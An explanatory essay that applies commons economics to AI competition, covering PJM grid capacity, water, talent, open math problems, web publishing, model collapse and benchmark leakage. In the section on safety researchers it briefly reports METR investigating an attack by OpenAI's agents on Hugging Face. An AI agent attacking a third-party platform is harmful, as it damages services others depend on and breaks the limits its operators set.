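A utility can easily exclude a customer from the grid by declining to connect a building or by switching it off first in an emergency. The obstacle is mostly legal. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that PJM proposed to make new data centers the first to lose power in a shortage, and that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM, rejected the plan in October 2026. Consumer advocates from five states have asked the commission to postpone the next auction, due on December 9, and to make data centers buy their capacity in a separate one. *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026) reports that PJM's lawyers called this a "sweeping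 change" unsuited to an emergency proceeding. Spare capacity is therefore a commons in the way that coastal fisheries were before governments extended their zones, because regulators could restrict access to it but are arguing about whether to.

The companies bear part of the loss. They pay the same high capacity price as everyone else, and a blackout would interrupt their business too, though many data centers have backup generators. They also face local opposition that can stop a project. But most of the 67 million people who share the reserve are not competing to build AI, so an agreement that suited the AI companies might still leave the reserve smaller than the public would want.

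### Can large buyers pay for enough new supply?

The industry replies that rich customers add to the supply of electricity as well as the demand. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. In October, according to Gayed, Google signed a deal with the power company Constellation that adds 890 megawatts of nuclear supply, which no government required it to do.

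Long contracts from big buyers do address a weakness in PJM's system. An auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant has to earn back its cost over decades. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM conceded in its May 2026 report, *Powering Reliability through Market Design*, that the present market can't secure enough capacity, partly because of this mismatch. If a technology company signs a 15-year contract, the builder can borrow against it. But the contract adds to the reserve only if the plant is new.

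The industry's case is weakest on timing. A data center can be running in two to three years, whereas a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report. By July 2026, prices had been high for several auctions, yet that month's auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 in the previous one. Over the same year, the capacity that PJM needs to meet its reliability standard rose by about 3,600 megawatts. Google's deal would cover about a quarter of that increase. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* cites PJM's forecast that peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. Meeting that growth would take about 30 more deals the size of Google's.

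PJM's own rules have made the timing worse. It normally holds its auctions more than three years before the capacity is due, but it held the latest only about 23 months ahead, too late for anyone to start a large plant. Under the plan that PJM (2026) filed in October, bidding for the backstop purchase would open in March 2027, 15 months before the start of the year whose gap it is meant to fill.

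The market monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, doubts that the companies can keep their White House pledge under PJM's current rules. Everyone buys capacity in the same auction, so the companies' demand raises everyone's price, whatever they pay for separately. Supply will probably catch up eventually, as the industry says, and new plants can restore the reserve however depleted it is. But recovery takes years, and data centers can draw the reserve down faster than new plants restore it.

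### Groundwater and the atmosphere

Of the resources in this section, groundwater best fits the definition of a commons. Each well lowers the water table for its neighbors, it is hard to keep landowners from pumping, and some aquifers take centuries to refill. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons this way in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed about 12 times as much. Farmers withdrew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, so the data centers' direct use for the whole year equaled less than four hours of irrigation.

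National water totals are a poor guide to the state of any one aquifer, because each basin is a separate stock. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the municipal water in 2021. Residents learned this only after a legal fight between the city and *The Oregonian* newspaper over whether the figures were a trade secret. Judging whether AI is depleting groundwater therefore requires naming the basin and listing its users, but the most important user may refuse to disclose its consumption.

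The atmosphere passes nearly every part of the test as a shared sink, and carbon dioxide stays in it for centuries, but AI accounts for a small share of emissions. The International Energy Agency estimated that the electricity used by all data centers emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly half a percent of emissions from burning fuel worldwide, and expected about 300 million tonnes by 2035. These figures include data centers that handle email, banking and video, so AI's share is smaller still. AI competition adds to the depletion of the atmosphere, but climate policy that covers all emitters would address it better than a rule about AI.

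### How much of the demand comes from the race

People would use a lot of computing power even if only one company sold AI. The evidence on how much competition adds is thin, but it suggests two main sources of waste.

Companies build and reserve capacity before they need it so that rivals won't get ahead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that investing too little was dramatically riskier than investing too much. This behavior harms the grid before any servers are switched on. A developer that wants one data center may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets the first answer, and each utility may then include the project in its forecast. PJM's *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, identifies double counting as a problem to avoid, because PJM uses these forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy.

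The effect on prices seems to have been large. In January 2026, the market monitor estimated that speculative forecasts of data center demand had raised capacity prices by 61 percent, compared with 4 percent for existing and committed data centers, according to a trade association's summary (*Watchdog*, 2026). Some of the forecast demand has since disappeared. The data center load that the utility company Exelon rated "high probability" fell by 40 percent, to 11 gigawatts, when Exelon began asking developers to sign contracts (Howland, 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*). In November, Howland (2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*) cited analysts at the investment bank Jefferies who thought lower forecasts could shrink PJM's backstop purchase from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630.

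If the analysts are right, most of the shortfall in the latest auction came from proposed projects that won't be built. Competition doesn't explain all of these proposals, since a single builder would also have compared sites. But a single builder would have had no reason to rush into several queues at once to stay ahead of rivals.

Rival developers also waste computing power by duplicating research. They keep their results secret, so each repeats experiments the others have already run and then trains its own model of roughly the same ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to serving users.

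If five developers of equal size each put about 70 percent of their computing into research, as OpenAI did in 2024, sharing one research program would cut their total computing by 56 percent. If only 30 percent went to research, the cut would be 24 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because rivals also try different ideas and a single program would miss some of them. The 2024 split is also old, and as people use AI more, duplicated research can account for a smaller share of computing.

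Competition also affects the rest of the demand through prices. Rivals undercut one another, which encourages people to use more AI, but to save money they also look for ways to produce each answer with less computing. A monopolist would probably need less electricity, partly because it would avoid duplicated work and partly because it would charge more and serve fewer people. Only the savings from avoiding duplicated work would clearly benefit society.

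## Skilled people and the places that train them

AI developers also compete for people. A researcher who spends a week on one company's model can't spend that week on another's, and her contract keeps other employers from using her time. Her time is therefore rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good, like a chip. In 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A university can't match that, but the money goes to the researcher, so the higher price of talent is a pecuniary externality, like the higher price of memory.

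Hiring experts doesn't reduce their number the way fishing reduces the number of cod in the sea, because a researcher who moves from Google to Meta is still a researcher and can move again. The number of experts falls only when they retire or leave the field faster than new ones finish training.

Competition could degrade the supply of future experts. Every employer can hire trained people without training any itself. As the economist Gary Becker described in 1964, a firm that pays to teach skills useful everywhere can lose the worker to a rival. Firms therefore tend to train too few people even without a race. A race could make this worse by drawing teachers out of universities or by eliminating the jobs in which beginners learn.

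### Professors who leave for companies

Professors are like a fishery's breeding stock, because a university that loses one also loses the teaching that professor would have given future students. Companies have also hired many of the graduates who might have become professors. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41 percent of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011 and about 42 percent into academia. By 2022, about 71 percent went into industry and about 20 percent into academia. But although academia's share fell, nearly as many graduates entered it in 2022 as in 2011 if the total number of graduates doubled over that period.

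The best evidence that departures hurt students comes from Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They tracked AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and the start-ups that students from those universities founded. When they first released their data in 2019, they had counted 221 such professors in North America, 68 of whom kept a part-time university post. After the departures, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, taught at top universities or worked on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

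Some other cause, such as a weak local economy, might lead a university to lose both its professors and its future founders. Gofman and Jin tested for shocks to the city or the university and found them unlikely to explain the result. They think the most likely cause is that founders learned less about AI. An earlier draft supports this explanation. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* reports that the effect was largest for doctoral students, who depend most on individual professors.

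But start-ups are a narrow measure of training. A student who founds no company may still become a good researcher, and the study doesn't weigh the students' losses against what the professors achieved in their new jobs. It also compares universities that lost professors with other universities, which doesn't isolate the effect of competition between AI companies. A single AI company would have hired professors too, because it could offer them computing power that no university could afford. But fewer would probably have left, because the company wouldn't have had to outbid rivals for them.

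This resource matches Hardin's pasture fairly well on the seven questions. A company that hires a professor gets all of her research, but every company that would have recruited her students shares the loss of her teaching. Companies that hire professors bear part of this loss themselves, but only years later. Universities can recover by hiring new professors, as long as enough graduates still want the job.

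### Junior jobs and the "cognitive commons"

Most professionals learn much of their work on the job, not at a university. Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that a profession's pool of deep expertise is a commons that AI could deplete. Firms used to hire beginners to do simple work, and the beginners became experts along the way, though no firm was trying to maintain the profession. Once AI can do the simple work, a firm saves money by cutting junior posts and plans to hire experienced people from elsewhere when it needs them. Each firm keeps the whole saving, but the resulting shortage of experts affects every firm that will need them. Firms still need experts, in Lovett's view, because only someone who knows a field deeply can catch the subtle errors in an AI system's work.

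Lovett labels this account of the whole profession "a structural prediction", "not an observed outcome". The paper's data come from other people's studies and concern individual skills and junior employment.

One of those studies followed doctors in Poland who had been using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, AI helped people do better on a task, but they had no significant advantage once they worked without it. The Polish study suggests that experts can lose a skill, while the experiment suggests only that people learned little from AI assistance, not that it harmed their skills.

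The main employment evidence is a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. As Lovett reports it, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent, relative to other workers, between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8 percent. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself instead of helping a person do it. Harvard economists Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) found a similar pattern in résumés from about 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than fired more.

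Other causes are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. The payroll study controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, but not for those that affect its junior programmers more than its senior ones. Lovett also cites evidence against the theory, including a Danish study that found no effect on workers' earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI. The data show fewer young people in some exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible cause, but they don't establish why managers made the cuts or whether there will be a shortage of experts.

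A shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 100,000 experts who each work for 30 years after 10 years of training. About 3,333 retire each year, and the same number finish training. If firms permanently cut their intake of beginners by 16 percent, the number of experts doesn't change for the first 10 years, so anyone who counted only experts would see no problem, just as Gordon's catch figures made the lobster industry look steady. The number then falls to about 94,700 after 20 years and settles at 84,000 after 40.

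Lovett calls the problem both a public goods problem and a commons. "Public goods problem" fits better, because firms are failing to contribute to training and nobody is overusing the supply of experts. This suggests paying for training, for example through a levy on employers, rather than setting a quota on hiring experts, which would do nothing.

These firms are banks, law firms and software companies, and the AI developers only sell them the tools. If a single developer had sold the same tools, banks would still have had a reason to cut junior posts. Competition among developers probably made the tools cheaper and available sooner, so it may have sped up the loss, but none of these studies measures that effect.

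### Can AI companies use up open problems?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies using unsolved problems as a benchmark, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls students and ideas the profession's "most precious resources". Professors often give students problems to develop their skills, and solving a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had understood something new. The medallists warn that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground".

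A few days earlier, Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had made the point on the social network Mastodon, writing that good open problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" (Tao, 2026). Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but almost none of these would teach a mathematician anything. Tao compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Left to Solve, a website for AI agents, gives a count of open problems in *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents*, but by Tao's reasoning this is closer to a count of all unsolved problems than of the good ones. Nobody has published a count of the problems worth a student's time.

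It is also unclear what a solution uses up. As djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, "Once a theorem is proven it stays proven", so nobody else can be the first to prove it. But people can still learn by trying to prove it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier, and says the attempt later made a whole topic at school easier to understand. He learned from it even though the case was already solved, but it may have helped that he thought it was open.

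A doctoral student is in a different position, because a dissertation has to contain something new. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes lists of open problems as targets for graduate students and recent PhDs. Anderson gave AI models three problems from one such list in algebraic combinatorics, with no mathematical guidance. The models produced solutions to two within a couple of hours, though Anderson had not yet checked them. If those solutions are correct, a student who had chosen either problem would need another topic.

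Solving a problem can also open new ones. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says he spent years on a question that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and that her solution opened many lines of work to which he could contribute. On this view, mathematicians replenish the stock of open problems as they draw on it, provided that other people can understand their solutions. Cohn thinks AI is much worse at explaining its proofs than at finding them. If so, AI companies are using up problems and leaving fewer new ones than human solvers would, but they could change that by spending more time on explanation.

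Mathematicians can exclude others from a problem only by keeping it secret. Tao reports that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a large AI effort to solve it first, and fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. People can train only on problems they know about, so hiding problems to preserve them for training would leave fewer for everyone else to learn from.

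Damage to students' motivation may be more serious than the loss of any particular problem. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) quotes a student who no longer feels like "putting in any effort at all" now that the models can do everything. This is an anecdote, and AI's ability to solve problems would reduce motivation whether or not companies publicized it.

Some critics say the profession should change instead. Levent Doğan, in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so they can hardly object when machines produce results efficiently. If departments gave doctorates for explaining an AI proof well, solved problems could train students too. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, compares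 the old skill to finding longitude at sea, once a great challenge and now a job for GPS. The comparison works for the answers but not for the training, because a sailor can use GPS without understanding longitude, but a mathematician who has never struggled with a hard problem may not be able to tell whether a new proof matters.

Competition gives the companies a reason to solve famous problems quickly and rush to announce the results, a complaint made in the declaration. A slower contest would probably leave the most famous problems open for longer and give people time to write up the solutions properly. It would protect ordinary dissertation topics less, since Anderson needed only commercially available models and anyone with a subscription could do the same. The companies also bear little of the loss, which falls on students and their teachers. Open problems can therefore lose some of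 their value for training mathematicians, but this is mostly an externality that AI companies and their customers impose on mathematicians. The companies suffer few of the mutual losses that would lead them to restrain one another.

### Should safety researchers leave the leading companies?

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to keep them under control. Many of the best known work for the companies that build the most capable systems. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, urged them to quit. He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. The researchers could instead join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that tries to build AI that is safe by design. Canada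 and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he says that it and similar groups lack time and people.

A few had already left. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

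Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside, which is the main argument for staying. They can study a model during training and warn colleagues before its release. A researcher might also fear that a less careful person would take the job. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and wanted to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Coxon saw this as fatalism, but it is a reasonable position for someone whose departure wouldn't slow anything down.

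Whether safety research is published matters as much as where it is done. If a company publishes a method for detecting deception in its models, the method is a public good because every developer can use it. If the company keeps it secret, the method protects only that company's customers, and rivals pay their own researchers to rediscover it. University researchers are freer to publish and also train students, so hiring them away can shrink the supply of both open research and future safety researchers.

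Some jobs also need people who don't work for the companies. A government that wants to check a developer's safety claims can't rely on the developer's own staff, however honest they are. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suggests that outsiders can do important work on the most capable systems. But it also shows that they depend on access, since reconstructing what the agents did would be very hard without records from the companies involved.

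One departure may change little if the company fills the vacancy from the same small pool. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, 600 of them in leading companies. If 50 leave for universities and the companies then hire 50 others from universities, they still have 600. Bengio's appeal would shift the balance between companies and universities only if the companies couldn't replace those who left, or if enough new people entered the field.

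Whether scarce safety researchers should be concentrated at AI companies therefore depends mainly on where they do the most good, which varies by job. Those who need to study unreleased models have a strong case for staying. The case for leaving is stronger for those who evaluate companies or could teach, because companies can't judge themselves independently and have less reason to train researchers for everyone else.

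### Does AI make experts less scarce?

If AI can do the research, training new researchers might seem unnecessary. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects something like this in his own field, imagining that fewer economists will carry the discipline's basic ideas in their heads because AI will give them the right answer. He finds the prospect disturbing but expects the benefits to economics to be enormous.

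Others think AI will make experts more valuable. In a report quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences says people will still have to choose promising questions, check whether AI results are reliable and put them to use. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) accepts that AI already produces "beautiful new ideas" and that people won't be able to keep up, but still expects demand for mathematicians to grow.

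Both could be right at different times. A machine that does a beginner's work makes beginners less scarce, but each expert who checks its output may become more valuable. The payroll figures fit that pattern, showing fewer workers in their early twenties and more aged 35 to 49. If AI later does the checking reliably too, experts will also become less scarce. Lovett accepts that the theory has this limit, because it assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight in important work.

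Whether the loss of junior jobs matters depends partly on how soon AI can work without expert supervision. In the example of 100,000 experts, if that happens within 10 years, the missing beginners never cause a shortage. If it takes 30 years, employers will have about 11 percent fewer experts than they otherwise would, and training replacements will take another 10 years.

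## The information ecosystem

People learn from what others have written, and AI developers train their models on the same writing. Someone who says that AI is exhausting or polluting "the information ecosystem" may mean the existing text and data, people's willingness to keep publishing openly, the reliability of what readers find (and the attention of those who check it), or the public questions that researchers use to test AI. Each needs to be tested separately for damage, because AI can harm some without harming the others.

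### Text that already exists

Copying a text leaves the original intact. After OpenAI trains a model on a Wikipedia article, people can still read the article and Google can still train on it. Existing text is therefore non-rivalrous, and competing developers cannot deplete it. They may still run short of text they have not already used. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that at some point between 2026 and 2032, developers would be training on roughly all the public text that people have written.

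As Garrido-Merchán explains, following work by Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but keeping it available depends on limited resources: the computers that host it and the labor of maintaining it.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, wrote that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, was using 50 percent more bandwidth for images and video than in January 2024. The main cause was crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, which were collecting pictures for AI models. Crawlers also cost more per page than people do, because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to its readers but has to fetch rarely read ones from a central data center, and crawlers request both. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most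 expensive traffic.

Smaller hosts have similar trouble. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes Eric Holscher of Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, as saying that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost the site $5,000.

Server capacity is therefore rivalrous, but owners can protect it fairly well. They can slow, block or charge crawlers, although some crawlers now pose as human visitors, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Owners can also offer one large download in place of millions of page requests. A Wikipedia editor commenting on the foundation's post complained that it had offered no such download of its images for over a decade. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material available in bulk, probably because their operators want one tool that works on every site.

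Competition adds to this load. If five rival companies each copy a site, the site has to serve every page five times. If they shared one copy, it would serve each page only once.

### Will people keep publishing openly?

A bigger worry is the supply of new writing. Developers train models on sites such as Wikipedia, or have the models look up answers there, and people read the models' answers instead of visiting the sites. With fewer visitors, a site gets fewer volunteers and donors, or less advertising if it is commercial. Its owners then close it to crawlers or put it behind a paywall. Later models and human readers, including people who never use AI, have less new writing to learn from.

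A company in this position resembles Hardin's herdsman. It keeps the user whose question it answered, while every company that would have trained on the lost future writing shares the loss. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this argument than for others.

Between March and August 2025, people viewed about 8 percent fewer Wikipedia pages than in the same months of 2024. Wikimedia's Marshall Miller, in remarks that FlowingData (2025) reprinted, blamed both generative AI and social media. By April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) was calling the decline "a structural shift".

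*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, on visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing them across the United States in May 2024 but didn't make them standard in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, then did the same with the French versions. The English articles lost about 5 percent of their search visits relative to either language, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, since only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

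Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes this way of measuring referrals. The company also argues that its summaries send readers to useful sites. That may be true of the discussion site Reddit, which the summaries often cite. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after AI Overviews arrived.

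The clearest fall in contributions is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is not officially available, and two were about mathematics, which the free version then did badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to the other sites. Weekly posts had already declined from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, but they then dropped to 40,000 in half a year.

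Perhaps the missing posts mostly repeated questions that Stack Overflow had answered years ago, in which case the public has lost little. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 percent to 53.8 percent. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics that already had plenty of material.

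These are shares, though, and if total questions dropped by more than 72 percent, the number of advanced questions fell too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the first six months, expert users cut back about as much as beginners and readers' votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests the site was losing good posts as well as bad ones.

Wikipedia is also attracting fewer new contributors. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of Wikimedia's board, reports that new registrations fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2025, while edits rose by 37 percent. Fewer people are doing more work, so the site would suffer more if some of them stopped.

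Many website owners have already restricted crawlers' access to their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 websites whose text appears in three widely used training datasets, checking each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, where owners list what crawlers should not copy. In April 2023, less than 3 percent of the text from the largest sites was completely closed to at least one of the tracked crawlers. A year later, the figure was between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the dataset. It rose most for news sites, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

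Owners can't rely on these notices, because robots.txt has no legal force and most crawlers ignore terms of service. The notices also affect people who have nothing to do with the AI race. Among the main sites in one dataset, those that shut out OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9 percent of the text, and those that shut out Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many academic researchers use, held 13.3 percent. Wikimedia takes a less drastic approach, charging companies such as Google and Meta for access and slowing down certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026).

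People can therefore become less willing to publish as their work is used, and that willingness may be slow to recover. A question-and-answer site needs people who know the answers to keep coming back. Once they leave, new questions go unanswered and other people leave too.

But AI companies don't all lose equally. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that conversations with a chatbot belong to the company that runs it. A company with a popular chatbot sees the questions that programmers used to ask in public, and often learns which answers worked, while its rivals see neither. It might come out ahead when a public site declines, whereas all of Hardin's herdsmen lose when the pasture fails.

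### Training on machine-written text

If people write less and machines write more, later models will learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), writing in *Nature*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successive model on text produced by the one before. They called the resulting degradation model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

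When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain plant, and that each new model learns only from 1,000 documents drawn at random from what the last model would write. The chance that none of them mentions the plant is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the new model won't write about the plant, so later models can't learn about it either.

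If some of the original human documents stay in the mix, the plant can return. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much milder damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then studied developers who add machine-written text to what they already have and throw nothing away, which is closer to how the web grows. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is at most the original error multiplied by

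1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with models of text, molecules and images showed the same pattern.

Machine-written data can do harm even when developers keep human data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found, also in theory, that even 1 percent of machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In practice, developers filter their data and train on machine-written material that they can check, such as solved mathematics problems. AI models have kept improving while the web has filled with AI text, so general collapse does not look imminent. Old archives remain usable, but they don't cover last month's software update or last week's election, so developers need new human writing mainly to keep their models up to date.

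### Machine-written pages and what readers believe

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written depend on which pages researchers count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI writing in 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Many English-language pages are too old for AI to have written them, and among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent.

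Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24 percent of all pages in August 2026, counting old and new pages in every language. Both teams used the same detector, so the gap must come from other choices. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and adjusted for the detector's mistakes. The marketing software company Ahrefs published a figure of 74 percent in 2025, which *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites, but it covers only new pages and counts any that include some AI content.

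Whatever the exact share of AI text, it is growing faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. AI text is most common on sites that few people visit. It appears on 27.5 percent of pages on the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of dog walkers and roofing contractors, but on 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites.

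Dolezal and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), studied websites published up to mid-2025. They found no statistically significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or its style more uniform.

Surveys don't show a collapse either. The polling center AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults, and only 37 percent said it was easy to know whether information in general is true, little changed from 2024. About a third expected AI to make it harder to know what information about the government is true, while 22 percent expected AI to make it easier. These answers are weak evidence of how reliable information is, since people who believe a fake don't know it's fake.

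An average can also obscure damage in places where false information matters most. By one count, campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, Nieman Lab reported that month. Some ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. Fortune reported that by October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of them without a disclosure.

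A campaign that runs an undisclosed fake keeps any votes it wins, while all campaigns suffer if voters stop believing genuine recordings. Voters' belief in recordings is therefore a commons, but the competitors who share it are the campaigns, which could have bought the same tools from a single AI company. The spending figures also don't measure how many viewers the ads fooled.

### Editors, reviewers and maintainers

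AI has made it much easier to write something that looks worth reading, but a careful person still needs about as long to check it. Suppose an editor can read 20 submissions a day and receives 15. If AI raises the number to 60, she must leave two-thirds of them unread or read them all less carefully. The attention she gives to junk is unavailable to honest writers, so they wait longer.

Volunteers who maintain software faced this problem early. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2025, he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports curl received were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a real flaw. He ended the project's cash rewards for security reports in early 2026. But AI also helped him in 2025, when a security researcher who used AI tools well sent him a list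 of problems that led to dozens of fixes.

Wikipedia's editors now spend time checking large amounts of AI text, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* article. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed to let administrators delete obviously machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion.

Reviewers with too many scientific papers to review can also hand the work to AI. Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, were written entirely by AI. Authors then get less of the human judgment that peer review is meant to provide.

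Editors and maintainers can protect their time by restricting who can submit work, for example by charging a fee or accepting work only from contributors they know. But this makes it harder for honest newcomers to contribute, and they are the people most likely to replace the current editors and maintainers one day. AI may eventually do more of the checking, which would ease the shortage of reviewers' time. Most of the people who send low-quality work are users of AI, and AI developers lose very little when their users waste volunteers' time.

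### Test questions that leak

Researchers use benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers, to compare AI models. Once the questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model can answer from memory, and a high score no longer shows that it can do the task. Anyone who posts the answers online may spoil the benchmark for everybody, because future models are likely to train on that page.

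In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

Benchmark makers can keep questions secret from developers, as Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, did with some of its questions. But outsiders then can't check whether the secret questions are fair. A spoiled benchmark can be replaced, but each replacement tends to be more expensive than the last because fewer people can write questions that the best models get wrong.

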